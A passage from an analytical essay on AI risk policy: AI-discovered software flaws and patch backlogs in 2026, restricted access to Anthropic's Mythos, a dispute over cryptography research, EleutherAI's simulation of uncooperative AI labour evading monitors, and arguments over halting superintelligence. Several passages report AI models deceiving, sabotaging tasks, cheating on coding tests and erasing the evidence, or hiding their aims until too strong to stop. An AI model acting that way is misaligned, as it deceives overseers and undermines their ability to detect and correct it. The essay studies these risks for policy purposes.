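The difference in scale is more serious. The flaw in MCAS was in every 737 MAX, but it caused a crash only when a sensor also failed, so the crashes came one at a time and each killed at most the people on board. Suppose a million copies of an AI agent each worked ten hours a day and met aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Together they would work 3.65 billion hours a year and fail catastrophically three or four times. They might also fail simultaneously, because identical copies can make the same mistake in the same situation. Some of these failures might be unrecoverable.

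A repair to an AI model can reach as many users as the fault did. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user within hours, much faster than airlines can modify a fleet. But if people have downloaded the model, a recall order cannot reach every copy. Many other repairs depend on separate organisations to install them, and in 2026 software makers faced a growing backlog of known flaws.

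## Software flaws found by AI in 2026

Nobody knows how to write a large program without security flaws, so software makers sell programs they expect to repair later. Researchers and criminals look for the flaws, and the makers release repairs, called patches, as they learn of each flaw. In 2026, AI greatly increased the number of flaws people found, which makes the year a good test of the claim that society can cope with AI by correcting failures as they appear.

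### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool under human control. They also think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are little more than personal judgements, because there are no comparable past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They would therefore choose policies that do good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

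Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor list would help in any future, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. Others, such as releasing AI models openly and letting several regulators compete, would help if AI stays an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend them cautiously for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

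They reject nonproliferation because the methods for building capable models are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher controls to keep the capability in few hands. Everyone would also depend on a single barrier. If somebody stole a model, or found a cheap way to train an equally good one, that barrier would fail for the whole world at once, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Resilience puts defences in many places, such as web browsers, hospital networks and the companies that make DNA to order, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

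In a May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" action by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor give such interventions three marks:

- They restrict an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has shown that it occurs.
- They limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
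- They bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the better the justification it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that society can manage without such measures comes from cybersecurity. Programs that search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone, including criminals, could download them. Yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Software makers could examine their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders could, and the security industry paid for much of the tools' development. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions did some harm, as when teenagers brought down some of the largest shopping sites in the internet's early years.

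The precedent is encouraging but covers only part of the problem. Those older tools found flaws, but a skilled person still had to turn a flaw into an attack, and the newest AI models can do both. Somebody also has to repair each flaw, and faster discovery doesn't by itself provide more people to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and officials to pass on warnings quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming. A president, by contrast, can restrict a few companies with one order, which helps explain why restriction is tempting. Supporters of resilience therefore have to defend the kind that governments will fund.

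### From discovery to an installed patch

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model introduced in April 2026, found a flaw in wolfSSL, free software that billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to pass off a fake bank website as the real one.

When a model finds a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, decide whether it is real and judge how serious it is. The finder then reports it privately to the people who maintain the code, who are often volunteers. By custom, the finder says nothing in public for about 90 days or until a patch is ready, because a public description would also help criminals. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release a new version. The flaw usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures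 (CVE), an international catalogue.

WolfSSL's maintainers had released their patch by May, while Anthropic was still withholding the technical details. But the patch protects a device only after the manufacturer adds the new version of wolfSSL to its product and the owner installs the update. There is no public count of how many manufacturers and owners have done so.

Some devices with known flaws will never be patched. VulnCheck, an American company that tracks which flaws criminals use, published 14 flaws in a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. Somebody tried to exploit one on a decoy machine an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the American national database, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches in March, so owners could only take the controller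 off the internet or replace it. Saboteurs had also compromised controllers of this make in an attack on the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets. France blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards for that attack, and VulnCheck sees no connection between it and the attempts on its decoys.

Patches can stop other software from working, so large organisations often test each one before installing it. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes how the unusually large batches of 2026 have strained the teams that do this testing. Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to fix problems caused by its September updates, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*.

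Hurried patching also played some part in the outages of November 2026, which hit several large companies and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the Associated Press reported that officials and companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Testing a patch before installing it makes it less likely to break an organisation's systems, but leaves them open to attack in the meantime.

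### Recorded and exploited flaws

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that assign CVE numbers had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws since January, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic takes the figure from VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI.

Many of the flaws had been in the code for years, and finding them gives somebody a chance to repair them, so the total does not show that software became twice as dangerous. Part of the rise also comes from changes in how people report flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes this in its account of an association of security teams' mid-year forecast of about 66,000 flaws for the whole year. The catalogue also leaves out some of the flaws that people find. Anthropic's partners alone found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models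 to more security teams*, so a great many must never have received a catalogue number.

Criminals use only a small share of recorded flaws. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4% and calculates it by dividing the number of flaws it has newly confirmed as exploited by the number published in the same period:

1,363 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1.4%

Not all flaws exploited in 2026 were published that year, since an attack may use a flaw published in 2023. Attackers have also had little time to exploit many of the flaws from the autumn. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thought it too early to tell whether exploitation would eventually rise as fast as discovery.

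If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles. VulnCheck confirmed 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025, according to its exploit intelligence report (2026). It confirmed 495 in the first half of 2026 and about 870 more by mid-November, for a total of 1,363. The count for those four and a half months nearly equals that for all of 2025. Some of these may be older attacks that came to light late, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

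The American government's list of exploited flaws, kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also shows that attacks have grown, but much less than discoveries. In late July, The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported no increase in exploited flaws on that list. By October, additions were up 37% on a year earlier, while published flaws were up 105%, according to figures from the security group Cisco Talos in Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026).

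There is little sign that flaws found by AI are especially dangerous. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI in the first half of 2026, criminals had exploited 14, or 1.3%. But correction often starts too late, whoever finds the flaw. Of all the flaws newly confirmed as exploited in those months, attackers had used 23% on or before the day the flaw was published.

### Microsoft's October patches

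On 13 October, Microsoft released patches for more than 1,400 flaws. It had fixed 180 in the same month a year earlier and 1,273 in all of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026). Unlike the CVE total, this figure counts completed repairs, and it is partly good news because it shows that a rich company with its own AI tools can repair flaws faster than anyone had before. However, it does not include the flaws Microsoft still has to fix or measure how many customers have installed the patches. ProPublica reported earlier in the year that Mythos was finding flaws in Microsoft's products faster than engineers could repair them, according to Developpez.com's *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA* (2026).

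One of the October flaws was in Windows, and attackers were already exploiting it when Microsoft released the patch. According to Tom's Guide, Microsoft credited the discovery to researchers, one of whom had used Anthropic's Claude. CISA gave federal agencies until 16 October to address the flaw.

Few organisations can treat 1,400 flaws with that urgency. Tyler Reguly, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, recommends starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws that had appeared on CISA's list by then in 2026, out of more than 4,000 that the company had patched. In June, CISA abandoned fixed patching deadlines, and it now tells organisations to begin with flaws that criminals are using and with machines exposed to the internet. Becker would have approved of spending the next hour of work where it prevents the most harm. But a flaw reaches the list only after somebody has used it in an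 attack, so the list doesn't help the first victims.

Organisations can also limit the harm from unknown flaws. Anthropic used Claude to look for code in 25 open-source projects that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, then blocked people who had not logged in from reaching about 20% of its code, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Removing access protects against every flaw in that code, including those nobody has found. This is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, but it doesn't require predicting the particular danger.

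### The Glasswing ledger

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to more than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. It lists each finding in a public ledger, at first only as a coded entry, and adds the details after the maintainers have had time to respond.

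| Stage | Open-source findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

All the figures except the last come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The last comes from Garrity's November analysis, in which Garrity also counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) presents the analysis as a harsh verdict on the project.

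Some of the 4,866 flaws have probably been fixed already. The ledger names a project only when the period of secrecy ends, which can be weeks after the patch, and this probably explains part of the difference between 217 and 629. Garrity noticed a similar gap in late summer and could not reconcile the two counts (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has said that its own number is probably too low because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

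Some of the reports also describe flaws that don't exist. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. Maintainers also rate the real flaws as less serious than Claude does. Of the findings both had rated by late summer, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while Garrity found that maintainers put only 51.3% there.

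Repairs are falling behind. Between late August and 2 November, reported flaws rose from about 2,300 to 5,087, while Anthropic's count of patches rose from 421 to 629, or about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need four years to deal with the 4,458 reports that have no known patch. The real backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are false and some repairs were not announced, but Anthropic keeps adding to it. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down as early as May, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

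Delay is also risky because other people may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders could find these flaws independently, criminals could too.

Companies that own their code have done much better. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in one version of Firefox and fixed them all. Anthropic's commercial customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another of its tools, Techzine reports. These companies had paid engineers on staff who knew the code and could release a new version themselves. A volunteer who receives dozens of reports from a stranger has to work out which are true. Stenberg had already ended curl's rewards for finding flaws in January because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team.

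Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent holds well for large software companies. Volunteers and the owners of abandoned devices need the kind of help that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say governments have failed to provide. Paying maintainers, or paying people to check reports for them, would address the bottleneck directly without restricting anyone.

Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, according to Hinton. If so, software could end up much safer than before, provided that maintainers fix the old flaws faster than programmers and their AI tools write new ones.

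### Restricting access to Mythos

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because, it said in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Ed Skoudis, who runs a security testing company, told IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) that the restriction was a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers got a similar model. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, worried that a collection of unrepaired flaws would itself become a target for spies.

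The restriction has two of the three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, and it denies the model to honest users because of what criminals might do. It lacks the third, because a company made the decision about its own product and no government bypassed its normal procedures. That makes it less of a threat to liberty than a licensing law, though it meant Anthropic alone chose who would be protected first.

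How long such a restriction delays attackers depends on how soon other developers match the restricted model. OpenAI introduced its own cybersecurity model a week after Mythos, also for approved users only, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, attackers could already do much of what the restriction was supposed to delay. Narayanan and Kapoor think models anyone can download are only months behind the best restricted ones. They accept that limiting access might help in the short run and call Glasswing important but insufficient.

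A company such as Mozilla can find and patch hundreds of flaws in a few months, but open-source maintainers working at their present pace need far longer. A delay before attackers get the same capability is therefore most useful when defenders use it to fix the flaws that would do the most damage, and when somebody pays for more people to do the work. Otherwise, many of the same flaws will still be open when attackers eventually get the capability to find them.

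Anthropic has loosened the restriction in stages. Since October, vetted security teams, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure have been able to apply for three tiers of access with fewer safeguards. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the members of the highest tier, who test systems such as power grids, according to CNA. This fits the aim of steering development, because the company can tighten or relax access as it learns how people use the model. A permanent restriction would be nonproliferation, with the single chokepoint that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. But schools and small hospitals gain little from access to a powerful model if they have nobody to install patches.

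It is not yet clear whether restricting access to Mythos prevented attacks. The number of exploited flaws rose in the second half of the year while access was still limited, but it might have risen more if Anthropic had released the model in April. Most of the resulting failures were recoverable, so it is reasonable to experiment with access. Such experiments would be much harder to defend if the danger were an AI that nobody could bring back under control.

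### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 the question became whether to restrict research as well as access. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times first reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency had also asked them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it.

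The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their reply of 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), announced no pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

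In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another government found the same weakness first, a pause in America would only have delayed the American response.

Secrecy is easier to justify for a weakness in a common encryption method than for an ordinary software flaw. The weakness affects every program that uses the method, and engineers may need years to replace the method everywhere. No later repair would protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded. But these facts are also a reason to continue the research, since engineers can't start replacing a method until they know it is weak. Pausing the research would delay that work, while delaying publication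 of the details gives them time to do it.

The American government has misjudged cryptography before. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that it once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on the technology. The precedent is only a partial guide, because those rules kept a protective tool from the public, while the 2026 request concerns knowledge that could help attackers.

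The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. It could gain from keeping a weakness secret after engineers should have been told. If a small team works with the agency, someone independent of both the NSA and the companies should be able to see the findings and set a deadline for telling the people who maintain the affected systems.

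## A simulation in which AI misbehaviour persists and is corrected

Like open-source maintainers facing a backlog of flaws, AI developers are in a race to repair misbehaviour in their models. Their task is harder because AI already does part of the work of building and testing later AI, so a model that misbehaves can weaken the checks on its successors. In 2026 David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this race. Many of its inputs are guesses, but it shows what correction would have to achieve to keep misbehaviour rare.

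### The quantities in the model

The simulation tracks the AI labour that goes into building later AI, such as writing training code and running tests. Johnston divides this labour into cooperative and uncooperative shares. Work counts as uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to reproduce that misbehaviour in later systems. The shares are measured by task, so an AI that cheats on one task in twenty does 5% of its work uncooperatively.

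Uncooperative labour has two sources. Accidental production, which Johnston calls leakage, happens when people or cooperative AI try to build a well-behaved system and partly fail. For example, developers might reward a model for passing tests and find that it has learned to cheat on them. Self-propagation happens when uncooperative AI passes its habits on, perhaps through training data it writes for its successor.

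Monitors and audits detect some of the misbehaviour, and developers repair some of what is detected. Cooperative labour improves detection over time, while uncooperative labour tries to avoid it. AI also becomes harder to monitor as it takes on larger and less familiar jobs.

### A simplified equilibrium

A much simpler illustrative version, not EleutherAI's own, shows why misbehaviour persists. Suppose AI does all the work, cooperative and uncooperative labour propagate equally well, and all corrected labour becomes cooperative. Let *q* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *k* the fraction of cooperative labour's output that turns out uncooperative (the accidental production rate), and *O* the share of misbehaviour that developers repair.

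In each generation, cooperative labour accidentally produces *k*(1 − *q*) of uncooperative labour, and existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself, which adds *q*. Developers repair a share *O* of the total, so the next generation's uncooperative share is:

(1 − O) × [k(1 − q) + q]

The share stops changing when this equals *q*, which happens at:

q = (1 − O)k / [1 − (1 − O)(1 − k)]

| Share of misbehaviour repaired (O) | Uncooperative share if k = 0.05 | Uncooperative share if k = 0.025 |
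|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without repair, uncooperative labour eventually takes over, however rare accidents are, because accidents keep adding to it and nothing removes it. Even modest repair prevents this, but the share of uncooperative labour reaches zero only if repair is perfect or accidents never happen. In the simulation, some misbehaviour would remain even if everyone wanted to pay for its removal, whereas Becker's optimum leaves some crime because preventing it would cost too much.

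The starting point makes no difference in the long run. If developers removed all misbehaviour from one generation, with *k* at 0.05 and *O* at 0.3, accidents would raise the share to 3.5% in the next generation and 9% by the fifth. To achieve the elimination aim, developers would therefore have to prevent or catch every accident in every later generation, as well as prove a system clean before its release.

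### The full model's forecast

Johnston set the model's starting values from published data where any existed. OpenAI's monitors had found deception rates of about 4.8% in its o3 model and 1.6% in the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind had found that its Gemini models sabotaged 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks. Johnston used these figures to set the observed rate of misbehaviour at 2.5%, and assumed that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, so the uncooperative share started at 5%.

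In Anthropic's audits, known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. That pace implies that developers repaired about 56% of what they detected, or 28% of all misbehaviour. Johnston calculated that an accidental production rate of 0.062 would explain the starting share of 5%.

When the simulation starts from these values, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there. It starts low because people still do most of the work. Johnston estimates that AI speeds up AI developers by only about 20%, after discounting the developers' own higher estimates. Human mistakes create some uncooperative AI, while self-propagation adds little at first and more as AI does more of the work.

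The simplified formula accounts for much of the rise. With *k* at 0.062 and *O* at 0.28, it gives an uncooperative share of 14%. But in the full model, repair gets worse as misbehaviour spreads, because more labour goes into avoiding detection and less into improving it. When the share reaches 25%, the model's equations imply that developers detect about 34% of misbehaviour and repair only 19%. With *O* at 0.19, the simplified formula gives 21%. The rest comes from Johnston's assumption that 70% of corrected labour is wasted, as when a filter blocks a model's output, instead of becoming cooperative.

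Johnston treats any share above 10% as high-risk but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the central forecast, AI does as much of the work as people after about a year, and the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that. Control weakens gradually, with no sudden change when AI labour overtakes human labour, so developers can't secure it by passing one decisive test.

Each of these changes would bring the share below 10% on its own:

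| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Accidental production | About half the estimated rate |
| Self-propagation | Uncooperative AI propagates about 30% less effectively than cooperative AI |
| Monitoring | About three times as much, relative to investment in AI development |
| Repair of detected misbehaviour | About six times as fast |

The first two mostly depend on how the world turns out to be, while developers could pay for the other two. Developers can repair only what they have detected, so even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%. As in the simplified version, lowering today's 5% without changing anything else does not help. Slightly worse values for several of the inputs, however, change the forecast to a complete takeover.

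### Observed misbehaviour as a warning

Developers see only the misbehaviour they detect. In the central forecast, the true share rises from 5% to 25%, but the observed share, calculated from the model's equations, rises only from 2.5% to about 8.5%. A company that compared its own measurements with the 10% limit would conclude that it was safe when the true share was two and a half times that limit.

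The trend in observed misbehaviour is more informative than its level. Johnston ran the model 900 times with randomly chosen inputs, and the share ended below 10% in 35% of the runs. The chance of this good outcome was 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, and 29% if it was higher. The same comparison separated the runs better when AI did five times as much work as people, with chances of 79% and 22%.

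These signals exist because uncooperative AI needs time to get better at avoiding detection. A sudden increase in misbehaviour therefore shows up as a temporary peak, even if monitors catch only a tenth of it. A gradual increase is harder to see. For every good run, there was a bad run whose rate of observed misbehaviour always stayed within two percentage points of the good run's. A rising rate is good reason for alarm, but development may be unsafe even when the rate is low.

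Auditors could learn more by retesting old models with new methods. Johnston compared several sets of Anthropic's published results and found that the same model tended to score worse under newer audits. The earlier audits had probably missed some misbehaviour, but Anthropic had also changed the tests and the models that judged them, so the newer audits may just have been harsher. If an old model's scores eventually stopped getting worse, auditors would have some evidence that they had found nearly everything, and could estimate how much the original audit had missed. EleutherAI's plain-language guide, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, therefore recommends that developers keep their old models, audits and development records, which would be worth doing even if the forecast were wrong.

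### How far to trust the forecast

The most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour propagates itself, since hardly any of today's does. Johnston plausibly expects this to change as AI does more of the work of training its successors, but nobody has measured how fast it is changing. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%, well below the danger line, instead of 25%, well above it.

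Other inputs are guesses too. Johnston assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as effective at avoiding detection as a unit of cooperative labour is at improving it, but sees no strong reason why it should not be ten times as effective. The estimate that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour is based on artificial tests and on how often organisations detect their own security breaches.

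The model also holds most of its rates constant. But accidental production might rise if models pursue broader goals that conflict more often with the rules, or fall if training methods improve. Johnston tried a rate of 0.9 to represent *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a new model turns against its developer. At that rate, monitoring and repair both had to become 30 times more effective to hold the uncooperative share down to just above 10%.

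Nobody in the model reacts to what happens. Real developers who saw misbehaviour triple might slow down or move staff to safety work, and a government might make them do so. The central forecast therefore projects what would happen if nobody steered. The model also leaves out one drawback of steering, because its corrections never fall on cooperative work by mistake.

Johnston considers the model least reliable once misbehaviour is common. Uncooperative AI might then attack the safeguards instead of avoiding them, and cooperative AI might lack the capacity to keep correcting misbehaviour. The 25% forecast falls in this range, so it is better evidence that the share could pass 10% than that it would stop at 25%.

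A share of labour is also a poor measure of harm, since it counts cheating on a test the same as sabotaging a safety system. A steady 5% would be tolerable only if the failures it caused were recoverable. If AI did a hundred times as much work, the amount of misbehaviour at that rate would also grow a hundredfold.

Johnston concludes that developers should spend about three times as much on safety, and that companies and governments should be able to change course quickly when warnings appear. The second conclusion has better support, because the figure of three depends on the guessed inputs, while reacting quickly would help across most of the outcomes the model produces.

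### Safety measures that only postpone failure

Monitoring has to increase relative to investment in AI, so it must keep growing as AI does. If it stopped growing, it might limit misbehaviour for some years and then fail when AI was more powerful. In *AI safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that safety measures that only postpone failure can be worse than none.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it would not stop her from falling eventually. Without it she will break a few bones, and with it she may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same structure and four premises:

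1. An AI safety failure will happen. They count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time. Most readers will reject the conclusion, and Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle about which premise is false.

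The third premise is realistic for some methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that a safety technique may work up to a certain level of capability and fail beyond it. The second premise is less certain, because greater capability may also strengthen safeguards, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this and need to claim only that failures get worse on average.

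A rough calculation shows how demanding the argument is. If the harm from a failure doubles with each year of AI progress, a measure that postpones failure by two years makes it four times as bad. To compensate, the measure would have to cut the harm done at any given level of power by more than three-quarters, or have a better than 75% chance of preventing the failure entirely. This ignores the benefits of two more years without a disaster, which could be large.

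### The replies they consider

Optimists deny the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this. First, every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch. Second, preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. Third, even if AI improved safeguards as fast as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a disaster.

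But optimists don't need perfect safety at any point. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1% this year and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be about 2%. Catastrophe becomes certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to stop falling because there is a limit to how reliable people and institutions can become. They may be right, but they support this with analogies rather than measurements.

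EleutherAI's model offers a rough test of the point about fluctuations. When Johnston let accidental production and self-propagation vary over time, control became harder, but failure was not certain. The proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the variations were.

Others accept that failure will come but deny the second premise, arguing that people can prepare to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these preparations depend on the same fallible people, that nothing can bring back the dead, and that some preparations will also delay the failure. They concede, though, that if someone fixed handles to the rock, the climber would get higher but could also grab them to slow her fall, so the handles might be a good idea overall.

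Many real safety measures, such as limiting which systems an AI agent can reach, make a failure less likely and also reduce the damage it could do. The argument is strongest against methods that make a model reliable enough to sell and use widely but do nothing to contain it if it fails.

### After the first failure

The best objection is that the argument compares only first failures. The climber presumably stops after she breaks her bones, but AI developers might carry on. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Without safety measures, there is a failure every year and the total harm is 15. If safety measures prevent the failures in the first and third years, the first failure is twice as bad, but the total harm is 10.

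In reply to a related objection, Cappelen and colleagues say that their reasoning applies to every climb, so the number of climbs makes no difference. The example shows that this doesn't follow, because safety can reduce the number of failures as well as delay the first. Their conclusion holds if a small early failure prevents the larger ones. If the failure in the first year persuaded everyone to stop, the total harm would be 1 without the safety measures and 2 with them.

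Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, a town and a city. If nothing can save the town and the city, it is still right to save the village, even though the first attack will then be larger. But if the village is destroyed, the town might improve its defences. They think nobody can be sure that an AI catastrophe is inevitable, so an early disaster might prevent a later one. They also suggest that AI that seems safe could attract more investment and so make the catastrophe happen sooner.

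The dispute therefore depends on whether people respond to early failures. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how they might. In their scenario, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody intervenes in AI development, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. If the first AI had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further research, as the *Hindenburg* disaster helped to end the use of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments have banned neither cars nor most sources of pollution.

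In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a published reply, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will work as warnings. Companies may dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, and a very large one may come too late. A capable AI might also behave well until it was too strong to stop, giving no warning at all. They also doubt that it is permissible to accept serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that they support using accidents that happen, but not causing or allowing them.

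That is a much weaker position than withholding safety measures, and near misses further weaken the case for withholding them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves think a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. In their scenario, the safety system could have saved the city, and the system's operators could have published what the AI had tried to do. People would then have been warned without anyone dying, though such a warning may be easier to ignore. Even after the first crash of a 737 MAX, regulators did not ground the plane.

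One online commenter on Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne pointed out that their argument overlooks the main safety measure some people propose, pausing or halting AI development. A pause does not help the climber get higher, so the third premise is false at least while the pause lasts. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

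## The proposed ban on superintelligence

In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed outlawing superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Supporters of a ban have the elimination aim in its plainest form, because they want nobody to build a superintelligence, rather than to see how one behaves and correct it afterwards. One of the best-known supporters is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years.

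### Yudkowsky's argument

In April 2026, after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky published an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Its argument has four premises:

1. Methods that control weaker AI may fail on a superintelligence.
2. If they fail, there may be no second attempt.
3. A superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other.
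4. Stopping one researcher, company or country only delays the outcome.

Yudkowsky concludes that the rule must apply everywhere and that states must be willing to enforce it.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about control methods by comparing AI with ordinary engineering. Engineers seldom scale up a design without trial and error, even when they know how it works, and nobody knows in detail how a large AI model works. Developers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model can talk like a person. When a bridge or an engine fails, engineers learn what to change, but they might not get that chance with a superintelligence, which could conceal its aims until it was strong enough to win. He notes that the latest models can usually tell when they are being tested, and that some have cheated on coding tests and then removed the evidence.

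The claim about delay rests on how easily the industry replaces people and firms. Yudkowsky expects that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, Google would appoint somebody else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to competitors, and Nvidia would sell its chips to other buyers. Halting 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, whereas closing one coal-fired power station leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air.

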